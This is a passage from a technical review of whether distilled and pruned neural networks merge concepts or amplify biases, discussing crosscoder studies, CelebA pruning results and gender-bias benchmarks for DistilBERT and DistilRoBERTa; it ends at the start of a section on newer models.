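Many published students are shallower than their teachers but just as wide. Haskins and Adams (*Distilled Circuits*, 2025) compared the language model GPT-2 with DistilGPT2, which has 6 layers instead of 12. They looked for the parts each model uses to continue a sequence of numbers scattered through a text. These include attention heads, which copy information between tokens. They disabled the parts one at a time by replacing their activations with averages from corrupted prompts, and measured the change in the logit difference between the correct number and the last number in the prompt.

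| What the head does | Change in the teacher | Change in the student |
|---|---|---|
| Finds the numbers | −33% | −88% |
| Copies them to the end of the prompt | −42% | −73% |
| Produces the next number | −35% | −78% |
| Finds repeated items | −28% | No such head found |

The student depends much more on each head and feed-forward block. Disabling one lowered performance by an average of 3% in the teacher and 12% in the student. Part of this difference is expected because the student has half as many layers, and so half as many parts to share the work. Its logit difference was also smaller to begin with (3.75 against 6.11), so the same absolute loss is a larger percentage. Haskins and Adams also found increases in two other teacher-student pairs, from 6% to 17% for BERT and from 0.8% to 2.2% for a Llama model with 8 billion parameters.

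They also report that one feed-forward block in DistilGPT2 does the work of two neighboring blocks in GPT-2. But both blocks help compute the next number, so combining them does not mix two concepts. A head in DistilBERT, BERT's student, is more likely to mix concepts. It finds numbers, as a head in BERT does, but it also seems to record which words are nearby. Disabling it eliminated the student's performance on the task, whereas disabling the corresponding head in BERT reduced BERT's by 7%.

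In another head, the student separated the next number from the previous one more cleanly than the teacher did. Haskins and Adams checked which tokens were promoted most strongly by the head that produces the next number in each model. GPT-2's head had the correct next number among its top five tokens in 87% of prompts and the previous number in 59%. For DistilGPT2's head, the figures were 97% and 4%.

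Haskins and Adams found the student's clearest failure to keep two things apart in a different task, which requires choosing between two names. Given "Mary and John went to the store, and John handed some milk to", a model should continue with "Mary". On such sentences, GPT-2 favored the right name by an average of 3.26 logits, or odds of about 26 to 1, while DistilGPT2 slightly favored the wrong one. DistilGPT2 has a name-copying head like GPT-2's, but it attends less to the right name.

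That failure concerns keeping track of people within a sentence rather than telling two general concepts apart. Haskins and Adams also did not examine a 6-layer model trained without a teacher. Such a model might fail in the same way, since having fewer layers limits how many steps it can carry out in sequence. And because the students and teachers had the same width, the comparison provides little evidence about whether a narrower vector merges concepts.

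### Comparing models with a shared list of features

A teacher and student of different widths have no neurons in common, so they are hard to compare directly. A sparse crosscoder avoids this problem by extending the sparse autoencoder to several models and learning one list of features for all of them. Each feature has a single activation on each token but a separate direction vector in each model. If that vector is long in one model and close to zero in another, only the first model appears to use the feature.

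Yu, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding On-Policy Distillation*, trained crosscoders on three models together: a student before distillation, the same student afterwards, and its teacher. The student had 1.5 billion parameters and a width of 1,536. Two of its teachers had 7 billion parameters and a width of 3,584, and a third was the same size as the student. The student wrote solutions to mathematical problems, and the teacher scored every token.

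The student gained no new features from distillation, not even the 42 and 30 that belonged mostly to its two larger teachers. More than 98% of the student's frequently used features stayed within 20% of their previous activation rates. With the same-size teacher, the largest changes often involved words used to direct an argument. For example, a feature for "Wait" became active 35% less often in the student, and it was also less active in the teacher.

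Yu and colleagues report that the directions of the student's features hardly changed during distillation, so the angles between them cannot have changed much either. This is evidence against the idea that imitation itself merges concepts. But the student was already narrow and fully trained when the experiment began, so any merging caused by its small size would have happened earlier. Yu and colleagues also did not measure how well the student separated any two concepts.

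A student's outputs can change even if its features do not. Yu and colleagues compared two students of another teacher, one of which had first trained on text written by that teacher. This warm-up added no features but changed how strongly the student used existing ones. When they added the same change to the other student's activations, without altering its weights, its accuracy on mathematical problems rose from 18.6% to 21.3%. In the same way, distillation could make a student rely more on gender when it predicts occupation without changing the direction that represents either concept. Detecting this would require testing the outputs or measuring how changing one concept affects the other.

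Baek and Tegmark (2025), in *Towards Understanding Distilled Reasoning Models*, reached a different result. They compared Qwen language models with versions trained on text from DeepSeek-R1, a much larger reasoning model, and found features specific to the distilled versions, including one for noticing the model's own mistakes. The difference may be real, because text from a very different teacher could teach a student more than scores on its own writing. It may also come from the method. Baek and Tegmark's crosscoder penalized the size of activations, which Yu and colleagues avoided because this kind of penalty can make shared features look specific to one model.

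The comparison does not test the effect of compression, because each distilled model was the same size as its base model. The crosscoder did not include the teacher, DeepSeek-R1, so the results do not show which of the teacher's distinctions the distilled models kept.

Baek and Tegmark measured how regularly the models arrange related words. In a regular arrangement, the step from "man" to "woman" equals the step from "king" to "queen". The distilled version of the smallest model was generally less regular than the base model, and the distilled version of the largest was more regular. But this measure cannot detect whether two concepts have merged. If a model stored only the sum of "female" and "royal", the words "man", "woman", "king" and "queen" would have the values 0, 1, 1 and 2. Both steps would equal 1, so the arrangement would be perfectly regular even though "woman" and "king" had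 the same value.

A crosscoder could provide a more direct test. A researcher would calculate the cosine between the feature directions for "woman" and "nurse" in the teacher and in the student. If the teacher's cosine is close to that of unrelated concepts but the student's is close to 1, the student has probably merged the two concepts. The result depends on whether the crosscoder found the right features, which is far from certain. When Korznikov and colleagues trained a sparse autoencoder on the output of their sparse block, the learned direction closest to each true one had an average cosine of only 0.465 with it. The crosscoders in both studies also learn by reconstructing activations, so they may be similarly inaccurate.

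### Evidence that distillation preserves concepts

Studies of image classifiers suggest that distillation helps a student retain more of what its teacher represents. *Explaining Knowledge Distillation by Quantifying the Knowledge* (Cheng, Chen and colleagues, 2020) estimates how much noise each part of an image can tolerate before a layer's activations change noticeably. If a region tolerates little noise, the network is using its details. The paper counts a region of the main object as a visual concept if it tolerates clearly less noise than the average background.

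In classifiers of bird species, the first of the three final layers had an average of 34.0 concepts per image in the teacher, 29.6 in the student and 22.5 in a control trained without the teacher. The order was the same in the other two layers. The pattern was less consistent on a collection of mammal photographs, where all three networks had between 36 and 37 concepts in one layer and the student had more than the teacher in another.

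The comparison with the control shows that imitation can direct a network towards the parts of an image that its teacher uses. The students had the same design as their teachers, so this is an effect of imitation without compression. The count of regions also doesn't measure whether a network keeps concepts separate. A network that uses details of both the beak and the tail gets credit for two regions, even if it then combines them into a single feature.

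Similarly, Kang and Kim's small distilled classifiers shared more features with their teachers than small controls did. Imitation may therefore partly make up for size in students that really are smaller, and a fair assessment of distillation has to count this benefit. Kang and Kim did not test whether the shared features were easier to tell apart in the student than in the control.

In *Transferring Visual Explanations*, Czufarow and Babin (2026) distilled a 152-layer network into a 34-layer one and compared the image regions that most influenced each prediction with the true outlines of the objects. When training put a low weight on the teacher's probabilities, the student located objects about as well as an undistilled network of its size, or slightly better. With a weight of 0.9, it did worse on every measure. On one fine-grained measure, distilled students did worse at every setting.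 These results only cover which parts of an image influence a prediction, and a network can rely on the right object but still confuse two of its properties.

### A test for pairs of concepts

Korznikov and colleagues' sparse teacher would allow a direct test of merging, because the researchers know which neurons are active on every token and what each one adds to the output. Let $v_i$ and $v_k$ be the output directions of two teacher neurons that are often active together. The tester would collect tokens on which only $i$ is active and tokens on which only $k$ is active. These are the internal equivalent of conflict cases. If $\bar{y}_i$ and $\bar{y}_k$ are a block's average outputs on the two sets, the separation between the concepts is

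$$D = (v_i - v_k) \cdot (\bar{y}_i - \bar{y}_k)$$

Dividing the student's $D$ by the teacher's gives the share of the separation that the student has kept. This adapts a measure that Shabalin and Piotrowski used to compare tokens on which one neuron is active with all other tokens. A share near 1 means that the student preserves the distinction on average. If the share is near 0, the student has either merged the two concepts or lost both. It has merged them if its output along $v_i + v_k$ still rises when either neuron is active.

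The tester would repeat this for dense students with 8,192, 4,096, 2,048 and 1,024 neurons, and for pairs of teacher neurons that are rarely active together. The two groups of pairs should have similar activation energy, since weakly active neurons are preserved less well in small students whether or not they are correlated. If the correlated pairs lose more of their separation as the student shrinks, compression is merging them. If they lose just as much in the 8,192-neuron student, the cause is density or training.

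Even this would test only one block, and the original activation vector would still pass around it. A harder test would narrow that vector throughout the student, so that no unchanged copy could carry the distinction past the compressed part.

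## Checking attribute predictions in compressed image classifiers

A network can mix concepts in its features without confusing them in its outputs, so a tester also has to check the outputs. The most direct evidence about outputs comes from image classifiers that were pruned rather than distilled.

### Which images pruned networks get wrong

Hooker, Courville and colleagues (2019) raised the concern in *What Do Compressed Deep Neural Networks Forget?* They trained 30 ImageNet classifiers at each level of pruning and compared them with 30 unpruned ones. Removing half the weights lowered average accuracy only from 76.7% to 75.9%, but 170 of the 1,000 classes gained or lost accuracy significantly relative to that average (about 50 would do so by chance). With 90% of the weights removed, average accuracy was 72.6% and 637 classes had changed.

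The researchers counted an image as affected if the most common label among the pruned networks differed from the most common label among the unpruned ones. At 90% pruning, 10% of the test images were affected. The researchers then asked 85 people to describe a mixed sample of affected and unaffected images. About 44% of the affected images required a fine distinction, such as between two kinds of crab, compared with 9% of the unaffected images. This fits the prediction that a smaller network loses fine distinctions before broad ones.

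But many of these images were ambiguous. The participants judged that a fifth of the affected images had a wrong or inadequate label. Storing the weights in 16 bits left accuracy almost unchanged but changed the most common predicted label on 2,019 images, about two fifths as many as 90% pruning did. So some of the apparent forgetting is probably ordinary disagreement between any two sets of networks on hard images.

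Hooker and colleagues also concluded that quantization does less uneven harm than pruning. Storing the weights as 8-bit integers, which makes a network about four times smaller, significantly changed 119 classes, while removing 70% of the weights changed 372. But at equal accuracy, pruning changed fewer classes. Networks with 30% of their weights removed had the same accuracy as one type of 8-bit network (76.46%), and only 68 of their classes changed.

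### Blond hair and gender

In *Characterising Bias in Compressed Models*, Hooker, Moorosi and colleagues (2020) trained networks to recognize blond hair in CelebA, a collection of about 200,000 celebrity photographs labeled with 40 yes-or-no attributes. Blond women made up 14% of the training photographs and blond men only 0.85%, so a blond man is a conflict case.

If pruning made a network rely more on gender, it should classify more women and fewer men as blond, whatever their actual hair color. The last column shows how each error rate would then change.

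| Error | Unpruned | 95% of weights removed | Expected if reliance on gender grew |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calls a non-blond man blond | 0.93% | 1.39% | Fall |
| Calls a non-blond woman blond | 4.12% | 4.39% | Rise |
| Misses a blond man | 62.65% | 67.92% | Rise |
| Misses a blond woman | 19.09% | 26.78% | Fall |

Hooker and colleagues emphasize the first row, because this error rose by 50% for men and only 6% for women, and doubled for older men. But the increase for men is less than half a percentage point, and a network that increasingly treated blond hair as female should make this error less often for men. All four error rates rose, so only two changed as expected. The unpruned networks already missed almost two thirds of blond men, and the gap in miss rates between blond men and blond women narrowed slightly after pruning, from 43.6 percentage points to 41.1. Pruning made the networks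 worse at recognizing blond hair, and affected some groups more than others, but these figures are not good evidence that it tied hair color more closely to gender.

### Forty attributes in one network

Iofinova and colleagues measured the ties between attributes directly. They trained ResNet18, a common image classifier with about 11.7 million parameters, to predict all 40 CelebA attributes at once. During training they gradually removed the weights closest to zero until 80% to 99.5% were gone, and repeated every run with five random seeds.

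In the table, interdependence is the average $R^2$ for predicting one attribute's output from the other 39. Bias amplification is measured for gender and averaged over the attributes associated with gender. A prediction is uncertain if its probability is between 10% and 90%.

| Weights removed | Accuracy | Interdependence | Bias amplification | Uncertain predictions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.4% | 0.310 | 0.017 | 13.9% |
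| 80% | 90.8% | 0.319 | 0.018 | 17.2% |
| 90% | 91.0% | 0.324 | 0.021 | 18.6% |
| 95% | 91.3% | 0.332 | 0.024 | 20.7% |
| 98% | 91.5% | 0.341 | 0.029 | 23.7% |
| 99% | 91.5% | 0.349 | 0.034 | 25.6% |
| 99.5% | 91.1% | 0.361 | 0.040 | 27.6% |

Interdependence rose steadily while accuracy held up. Bias amplification changed little until 90% to 95% of the weights had been removed, then grew faster. Bias amplification for age more than doubled, from 0.006 to 0.015, but for pale skin it stayed close to zero.

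Interdependence was slightly higher in the sparsest networks than in the unpruned ones for 39 of the 40 attributes. It rose most for vague attributes such as "big nose" (from 0.36 to 0.50) and "high cheekbones" (from 0.60 to 0.72), and hardly changed for gender (from 0.74 to 0.76).

Iofinova and colleagues suggest that a more compact representation makes attributes more entangled. All 40 predictions depend on the same final hidden layer, so if it carries fewer independent features, the predictions have to vary together more. This is plausible, but they inferred it from the outputs rather than from the directions of the features. Removing scattered weights also leaves the layer's nominal width unchanged, although some units may have lost all their connections when 99.5% of the weights are removed.

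Some of the increase in interdependence may come from improved accuracy, because random errors lower $R^2$ and the unpruned networks made more errors than the pruned ones. Accuracy and interdependence rose together up to 98% pruning, so the pruned networks may partly have been reproducing real correlations more faithfully. Improved accuracy can't explain the last two steps, where accuracy fell and interdependence rose by another 0.020. Bias amplification, which unlike interdependence compares the outputs with the true labels, also grew throughout.

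The pattern held for a larger network and for networks pruned after training. Pruning after training is closer to compressing an existing teacher. In a smaller network, the pattern appeared at slightly lower levels of pruning. On a collection of animal photographs, interdependence fell slightly instead. But all animals of a species have the same labels in that collection, so a network can predict the labels just by recognizing the species.

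Most of the bias in the sparsest networks was already present in the unpruned ones. Across attributes, bias amplification in the unpruned networks explained 73% of the variation in bias amplification in the sparsest. Pruning therefore mostly strengthened associations the unpruned networks already exaggerated, rather than creating new ones.

### Networks trained on one attribute

Iofinova and colleagues found that networks trained to predict only one attribute were biased even without pruning, and that pruning had little effect on them. Among unpruned networks, gender bias amplification for "oval face" was about 0.15 in a single-attribute network and 0.04 in one trained on all 40 attributes. For "big nose", the figures were 0.11 and 0.03. When the researchers artificially linked an attribute to gray photographs by turning most photographs with that attribute gray, pruning strengthened the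 link only slightly.

This result may arise because training a network to predict only one attribute doesn't reward it for keeping gender apart from face shape. Lack of space can't explain the result, since an unpruned network has more than enough for one attribute. In all five pairs the researchers tested, networks trained to predict gender or age along with another attribute were about as biased as networks trained on that attribute alone. The researchers suggest that predicting many facial features gives a network a richer representation, which heavy pruning then removes.

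A student's training task may therefore matter more than its size. Even a large student could lose the separation between concepts if a company distills it from a broad teacher for one narrow task.

### Changing the thresholds

Pruned networks also assigned uncommon attributes less often. The sparsest networks labeled only about 50% as many faces "oval" as the true labels include, compared with 84% for the unpruned networks. This alone can produce bias amplification. Suppose, as a made-up example, that 70 of 100 people with oval faces are women. A network that labels only the 50 highest-scoring faces "oval" will mostly include typical examples. If 44 of them are women, bias amplification is 0.88 − 0.70 = 0.18. A lower threshold would include more of the men.

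Iofinova and colleagues therefore adjusted the threshold for each attribute until the network assigned it at the correct overall rate on a separate set of photographs. The adjustment ignored gender and age, but it reduced bias amplification at every level of pruning and almost eliminated it up to 90%, so the amplification at those levels came largely from the thresholds. A tester should adjust the thresholds of both the teacher and the student in the same way before concluding that the student has entangled two attributes.

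For the sparsest networks, the researchers also tried substituting the correct labels for the predictions on photographs where the unpruned network was least certain. Replacing 5% of the predictions lowered average bias amplification by 23% at 99.5% pruning, and replacing 10% lowered it by 35%. Using the unpruned network's labels instead of the correct ones also helped, mainly at 99% pruning and above. A fixed list of replacement labels only works for images the developer has in advance. For new photographs, someone would have to run the larger network as well, which would lose much of the benefit of compression.

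### How capacity affects bias amplification

In *A Systematic Study of Bias Amplification*, Hall, van der Maaten and colleagues (2022) varied network capacity without pruning, by changing the depth, width and weight decay of networks they trained from scratch. The networks sorted small photographs into two classes. The researchers inverted the colors of some photographs, more often in one class than in the other, which made inversion a misleading but easily visible clue. They trained 20 networks for each setting.

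Bias amplification was high in the smallest networks, lower in medium-sized ones and higher again in the largest. Hall and colleagues suggest that a small network relies on whatever is easiest to detect, which here was the inversion, while a large one can detect both the object and the inversion and uses the inversion to become more confident. Making a network smaller can therefore increase or reduce bias amplification, depending on its original size. Accuracy kept rising with depth and width, so choosing the most accurate network would not have minimized the bias.

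The left side of the V depends on the misleading clue being easier to recognize than the class. In an experiment that blended a photograph of the class with one of the misleading clue, networks amplified the bias only when the clue was more visible. The clue also affected networks most early in training, which is another reason to let student networks finish training before comparing them.

The CelebA results are consistent with this. The unpruned network was uncertain about gender in only 3% of photographs but about oval faces in 35%, so gender was an easy substitute for judging face shape. Gender bias amplification for "oval face" rose from 0.04 in the unpruned network to 0.17 in the sparsest. Blond hair is strongly associated with gender but easier to see (the unpruned network was uncertain about it in 8% of photographs), and its bias amplification rose only from 0.024 to 0.036.

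### From pruned networks to distilled students

No study since 2024 appears to have repeated the interdependence measure on distilled students. Mohammadshahi and Ioannou came closest by comparing a teacher, distilled students and a control on CelebA, but each network predicted only one attribute, so it had no other outputs to compare.

The pruning results are hard to apply to distilled students because scattered pruning preserves the width of every layer, whereas a student with as many layers as its teacher and 20% of the teacher's parameters would be only about 45% as wide. Pruning to 20% of parameters raised interdependence by only 0.009, and a ResNet18 student has 46% of the parameters of its ResNet50 teacher. But if width keeps attributes separate, even moderate distillation could do more harm than these figures suggest.

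Related evidence from students is mostly unfavorable. *Do Students Debias Like Teachers?* (Cheng, Agarwal and Amiri, 2025) tested distillation on CelebA and three other data sets, using ordinary training and eight methods for reducing bias. It measured the gap between a network's performance on ordinary examples and on hard ones that break a misleading pattern. On average, this gap was larger in students than in teachers, and 2.2 points larger than in controls. Most of the difference from the controls came from better performance on ordinary examples, since performance on the hard ones hardly changed. A better teacher didn't necessarily help, since giving the smallest student a larger one widened its gap from 6.5 to 8.1 points under ordinary training. These averages combine text and images, so they don't show how large the effect was on CelebA.

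*Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?* (2025) cites five studies in which distillation into a weaker student reduced performance on minority groups. In *Investigating the Robustness of Subtask Distillation under Spurious Correlation* (2026), student image classifiers became less accurate as more of their training images contained a handwritten digit correlated with the label. When every image contained one, some students did little better than guessing. Students that also learned to match the teacher's hidden layers generally did better than those that learned only from its outputs.

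## Checking social bias in distilled language models

Researchers have compared distilled language models with their teachers on many tests of social bias, and the results conflict. Most of the evidence comes from BERT and RoBERTa, two teachers that predict missing words in text, and their public students, DistilBERT and DistilRoBERTa. Like DistilGPT2, both students have half as many layers as their teachers but the same width, so they provide little evidence about the effects of narrowing.

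### Two students on six tests

Silva, Tambwekar and Gombolay (*Towards a Comprehensive Understanding and Accurate Evaluation of Societal Biases*, 2021) found mostly stronger bias in the students. Using other tests, Gonçalves and Strubell (*Understanding the Effect of Model Compression on Social Bias*, 2023) found mostly weaker bias in DistilBERT and mixed results for DistilRoBERTa. Zakizadeh, Eskandari Miandoab and Pilehvar (*DIFAIR*, 2023) found that both students looked much fairer on sentences that give no clue to a person's gender.

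The table combines their results for gender. Silva and colleagues' first test compares the probabilities a model assigns to sentences about men and women feeling an emotion. Their second, pronoun ranking, compares the male and female words in context, which partly removes a model's general bias toward one gender. SEAT compares sentence vectors. CrowS-Pairs and StereoSet count how often a model assigns a higher probability to a stereotyped option than to one that goes against the stereotype.

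| Test | Unbiased score | BERT | DistilBERT | RoBERTa | DistilRoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence probability | 0 | 3.7 | 6.1 | 4.4 | 12.6 |
| Pronoun ranking | 0 | 3.2 | 4.5 | 3.8 | 6.9 |
| SEAT | 0 | 0.62 | 0.14 | 0.94 | 1.00 |
| CrowS-Pairs | 50 | 57.3 | 51.2 | 60.2 | 52.9 |
| StereoSet | 50 | 60.3 | 51.6 | 66.3 | 64.3 |
| DiFair, neutral sentences | 100 | 63.7 | 93.3 | 73.5 | 93.5 |

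The first two rows average the size of the bias over four emotions, ignoring its direction. For BERT and its student, these rows cover the versions that ignore capital letters. Both students look more biased than their teachers in these rows and less biased in the last three. On SEAT, DistilBERT scored lower than its teacher, and DistilRoBERTa scored slightly higher than its own.

### Stronger preferences in public students

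DistilRoBERTa's sentence-probability score is almost three times its teacher's, but it is nearly the same for every emotion (12.6 for anger, fear and joy, and 12.4 for sadness). The student therefore assigns higher probability to sentences about men whichever emotion they describe, so its bias doesn't tie gender to any particular emotion.

Pronoun ranking gives better evidence of such a tie because its scores differ between emotions. A positive score means the model favors men, and a negative one means it favors women. In the version of DistilBERT that distinguishes capital letters, the score is 2.2 for anger and −9.2 for joy, a gap of 11.3 points, compared with 7.3 in BERT. The gap is also larger in DistilRoBERTa than in RoBERTa (5.8 against 3.1) and in the other DistilBERT than in its teacher (7.9 against 6.9). However, the scores appear to be t statistics, which also grow when a model's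 preferences become more consistent across sentences, even if they are no stronger on average.

The results for race don't follow the same pattern. DistilBERT's preference for sentences with African-American names was stronger than BERT's in both versions. DistilRoBERTa's was about half as strong as RoBERTa's, even though its preference for sentences about men had nearly tripled.

### Students of different depths and widths

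Hessenthaler, Strubell and colleagues (2022), in *Bridging Fairness and Environmental Sustainability in Natural Language Processing*, trained their own students so that they could vary one property at a time. They distilled students with 1 to 12 layers from three BERT teachers that judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or is neutral towards it.

One of their bias tests uses almost two million sentence pairs, such as "The physician bought a car" and "The woman bought a car". The correct answer is "neutral", because the first sentence doesn't reveal the physician's gender. Students with 6 to 12 layers were often less likely than their teachers to give that answer, and they also looked more biased on most of the other tests. On most tests, bias was highest at 4 layers. Students with fewer layers were mostly less biased, but also much less accurate. Ahn and colleagues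 found a similar trend for gender bias when they varied the number of layers.

The sentence-pair test counts every answer other than "neutral" as bias, whichever gender it favors. A student that is worse at recognizing neutral pairs will therefore look more biased even if it treats men and women alike.

The 12-layer students are the most useful for finding the cause because they are as large as their teachers. Hessenthaler and colleagues suggest that models with limited capacity rely more on biases in the data, but that can't explain higher bias in a student that has lost no capacity. Imitation might explain it, but so might the students' random starting weights, since the teachers had already learned from a large collection of text. When the researchers started a 4-layer student from some of its teacher's weights instead, its accuracy and bias scores changed considerably.

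The researchers also varied the width of 4-layer students from 768 down to 96. The bias scores mostly stayed in the same range as the teachers', and the direction of change depended on the test and the social group. This is the most direct test of width in these studies, and it doesn't show that narrower students consistently have stronger social associations. The scores varied widely, especially among the three teachers, so the results can't rule out a modest effect. One test used almost two million sentence pairs, so a small test set can't explain that variation.

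### Why weaker students can look fairer

Xu and Hu (2022), in *Can Model Compression Improve NLP Fairness?*, found signs that distillation reduced bias in GPT-2. They distilled the 12-block model into students with 4 to 10 blocks, using about 1% of a large collection of web pages. They tested the students on WinoBias, which has 1,584 examples. In each, a model chooses between sentences that differ only in a pronoun, such as whether a farmer asks what "he" or "she" could do to help. The smaller the student, the less often it chose the stereotyped sentence. On StereoSet, however, bias hardly changed, and Xu and Hu call their results on bias inconclusive.

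The smaller students also predicted ordinary text less well, which Xu and Hu acknowledge as a weakness of the comparison. A model that chose at random would pick the stereotyped sentence half the time and so score as perfectly fair. A student that has lost some of its knowledge of language can therefore score closer to 50% without treating men and women any more fairly.

DistilBERT's StereoSet result may be an extreme case. StereoSet also measures how often a model prefers a meaningful option to an unrelated one. On this language score, BERT reached 84.2% and DistilBERT only 53.9%, close to the 50% expected from guessing. DistilBERT's stereotype scores for gender, race and religion were also within two points of 50%, so they are almost no evidence about its bias. DistilBERT fills in missing words reasonably well on other tests, so its low language score is suspicious and could be due to an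 error in the evaluation.

DistilRoBERTa's language score was close to its teacher's (89.2% against 89.0%), and its stereotype scores differed from the teacher's by no more than about two points for any of the three attributes. Its gender score on CrowS-Pairs was more than seven points lower, but that test has only about 260 pairs on gender, so the standard error of a single score is about three points. On religion, DistilRoBERTa scored higher because it made three more stereotyped choices out of 105.

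Small models might also be less biased even without distillation. Gonçalves and Strubell tested the Pythia language models, which were all trained on the same text without a teacher. At each model's best language score during training, the StereoSet gender score was 59.8 for the model with 70 million parameters and 69.0 for the one with 6.9 billion. Xu and Hu saw no such trend in three sizes of DialoGPT, a dialogue model, and concluded that distillation rather than size had reduced bias in their students. But DialoGPT differs too much from those students to serve as a control trained from scratch.

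### Lost knowledge of gender

Zakizadeh and colleagues designed DiFair to check whether a model that looks fair still uses gender information when it is relevant. They collected 2,506 sentences and hid one gendered word in each. In 984 of them, another word reveals the missing gender, so a good model should give one gender a clearly higher probability. The other 1,522 contain no such clue, and a fair model should give both genders the same probability.

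For each sentence, they compare the probabilities of the most likely male word and the most likely female word, and average the difference:

$$D = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} \big|p_n^{\text{male}} - p_n^{\text{female}}\big|$$

The gender-specific score is $D$ on the 984 sentences that reveal gender, and the gender-neutral score is $1-D$ on the other 1,522. Both appear below as percentages.

| Model | Gender-specific score | Gender-neutral score | First choice is a gendered word |
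|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 58.0 | 63.7 | 80.0% |
| DistilBERT | 29.7 | 93.3 | 58.3% |
| RoBERTa | 57.8 | 73.5 | 80.5% |
| DistilRoBERTa | 32.4 | 93.5 | 66.4% |

The students look much fairer on neutral sentences, but they lost 49% and 44% of their teachers' gender-specific scores. The last column shows how often a model's first choice for the gap in a gender-specific sentence is a gendered word of either kind. The students choose other words more often, which leaves less probability for both "he" and "she" and may explain both results.

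Suppose a teacher completes a neutral sentence with "he" 60% of the time and "she" 20%, while a student uses them 15% and 5% of the time. Both models favor "he" three to one, but the difference falls from 40 percentage points to 10, so the neutral score rises from 60 to 90.

Lower confidence of this kind can explain only about three fifths of the improvement in each student. If every difference in DistilBERT had shrunk in the same proportion as the gender-specific score, its neutral score would have risen to about 81, but it rose to 93. The same calculation gives 85 for DistilRoBERTa. The rest of the improvement may be a real reduction in bias, or gendered words may have lost even more probability in neutral sentences.

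The effect also appears without distillation. ALBERT-base, which has few parameters and was trained without a teacher, had a gender-specific score of 25.3 and a gender-neutral score of 95.7.

### Why a higher score is not yet an entanglement

Most of these tests have no correct answer. A model that completes a sentence about a nurse with "she" may be relying on the fact that most nurses are women, and it may still say "he" when the text describes a man. A stronger preference in the student than in the teacher is a warning sign, but it doesn't show that the student has stopped distinguishing gender from occupation. Hessenthaler and colleagues conclude that students generally inherit their teachers' biases, so when a preference is stronger in the student, distillation has usually strengthened an existing association rather than created a new one.

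Silva and colleagues also showed that a model can become less biased on one test and more biased on another. While training RoBERTa on a commonsense reasoning task, they penalized it for bias on WEAT, the word-level version of SEAT. The WEAT scores for gender fell almost to zero, but the pronoun-ranking score for fear rose from 8.0 to 36.8, and the preference for sentences about men became one for sentences about women. A researcher using only WEAT would have concluded that the model had almost no gender bias.

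DiFair's gender-specific sentences do have correct answers, but the score ignores them. Because $D$ uses the absolute difference, a model that confidently chooses the wrong gender scores as well as one that confidently chooses the right one. A small change would correct this:

$$S = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} \frac{p_n^{\text{right}} - p_n^{\text{wrong}}}{p_n^{\text{right}} + p_n^{\text{wrong}}}$$

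This score runs from −1 to 1, and it doesn't change if a student lowers the probabilities of both genders by the same proportion. A tester would calculate it separately for ordinary cases and conflict cases. $S$ should fall on both if the student has only lost some of its knowledge of gender, but mainly on the conflict cases if it has come to rely on occupation to infer gender.

### Accuracy on conflict cases

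*Are Compressed Language Models Less Subgroup Robust?* (Gee, Zugarini and Quadrianto, 2024) came closer to such a test, although for a grammatical association rather than a social one. In MultiNLI, a collection of sentence pairs, 76% of the training pairs whose second sentence contains a word such as "no" or "never" are contradictions. The remaining pairs with such a word are conflict cases, and they make up less than 2% of all the training pairs.

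Gee and colleagues trained BERT and its compressed versions on this task, with five random seeds each, and measured accuracy on the group of examples each model handled worst. The table shows some of their results, with each model's depth and width added.

| Model | Layers | Width | Average accuracy | Worst-group accuracy | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-Base | 12 | 768 | 82.6% | 64.1% | 18.5 |
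| DistilBERT | 6 | 768 | 80.1% | 58.4% | 21.7 |
| BERT-Medium | 8 | 512 | 79.0% | 55.5% | 23.6 |
| BERT-Small | 4 | 512 | 75.9% | 47.4% | 28.5 |
| BERT-Mini | 4 | 256 | 72.6% | 40.5% | 32.1 |
| BERT-Tiny | 2 | 128 | 64.9% | 19.3% | 45.6 |

Worst-group accuracy falls faster than average accuracy as the models get smaller. Reducing either depth or width seems to widen the gap, since BERT-Medium and BERT-Small differ only in depth, and BERT-Small and BERT-Mini differ mainly in width. Lost knowledge alone can't explain BERT-Tiny's accuracy of 19%, because guessing among the three possible answers would be right 33% of the time. Something must be systematically misleading the model, most likely the negative words.

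This is good evidence that small models rely more on a misleading clue, but it may not be evidence about distillation. Gee and colleagues describe all these smaller models as distilled. Turc and colleagues, who introduced the four models from BERT-Medium to BERT-Tiny, first trained such models on ordinary text without a teacher and distilled them only afterwards, for particular tasks. If the public versions come from that first stage, they are closer to controls trained from scratch, and their widening gap is an effect of size.

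Another student, TinyBERT with 6 layers, did better than BERT-Base, with a worst-group accuracy of 72.7%. When Gee and colleagues repeated TinyBERT's general distillation, their model reached only 54.0%. They suspect that the public TinyBERT had also learned from a teacher on MultiNLI. If so, distillation on the task may have helped with the conflict cases.

The results on two other collections are harder to interpret. In one, CivilComments, models identify toxic online comments, some of which mention a group such as women or Muslims. Six of the seven smaller models had higher worst-group accuracy than BERT-Base, which reached 52.2%. Gee and colleagues suggest that BERT-Base overfits these data. But most of the smaller models were more accurate than BERT-Base on toxic comments whether or not the comments mentioned a group. They may simply have labeled more comments toxic, and adjusting BERT-Base's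 threshold could have had the same effect.

The three smallest models had a worst-group accuracy of zero on US Supreme Court opinions. Some groups in that test set contain only three or four opinions, so a few errors are enough to produce this result.

In *An investigation of structures responsible for gender bias in BERT and DistilBERT*, Leteno, Gourru and colleagues (2024) trained both models on the same labeled short biographies to predict each person's occupation from 28 options. They then measured how differently each model treated men and women in the same occupation. For most occupations, the two models were about equally fair. For those with the greatest gender imbalance, DistilBERT was as fair as BERT or fairer. Overall accuracy was similar.

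The training data affected the average gap in treatment much more than distillation did. The gap was 0.42 when the biographies reflected the actual imbalance between men and women in each occupation, and 0.13 when Leteno and colleagues used equal numbers of men and women.

To find where the bias arises, the researchers disabled the attention heads with the same number in every layer, one number at a time, and measured fairness again. In rare occupations with few men or few women, fairness varied more with the choice of heads in BERT than in DistilBERT, so they conclude that DistilBERT's heads contribute to bias more evenly. The heads responsible also changed when they retrained a model. Heads with the same number need not do related work, so the finding doesn't show whether DistilBERT stores gender and occupation in more similar directions.

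### Evidence from newer models

These teacher-student comparisons all use models from 2018 and 2019 or their smaller versions. The evidence for newer models is less direct.

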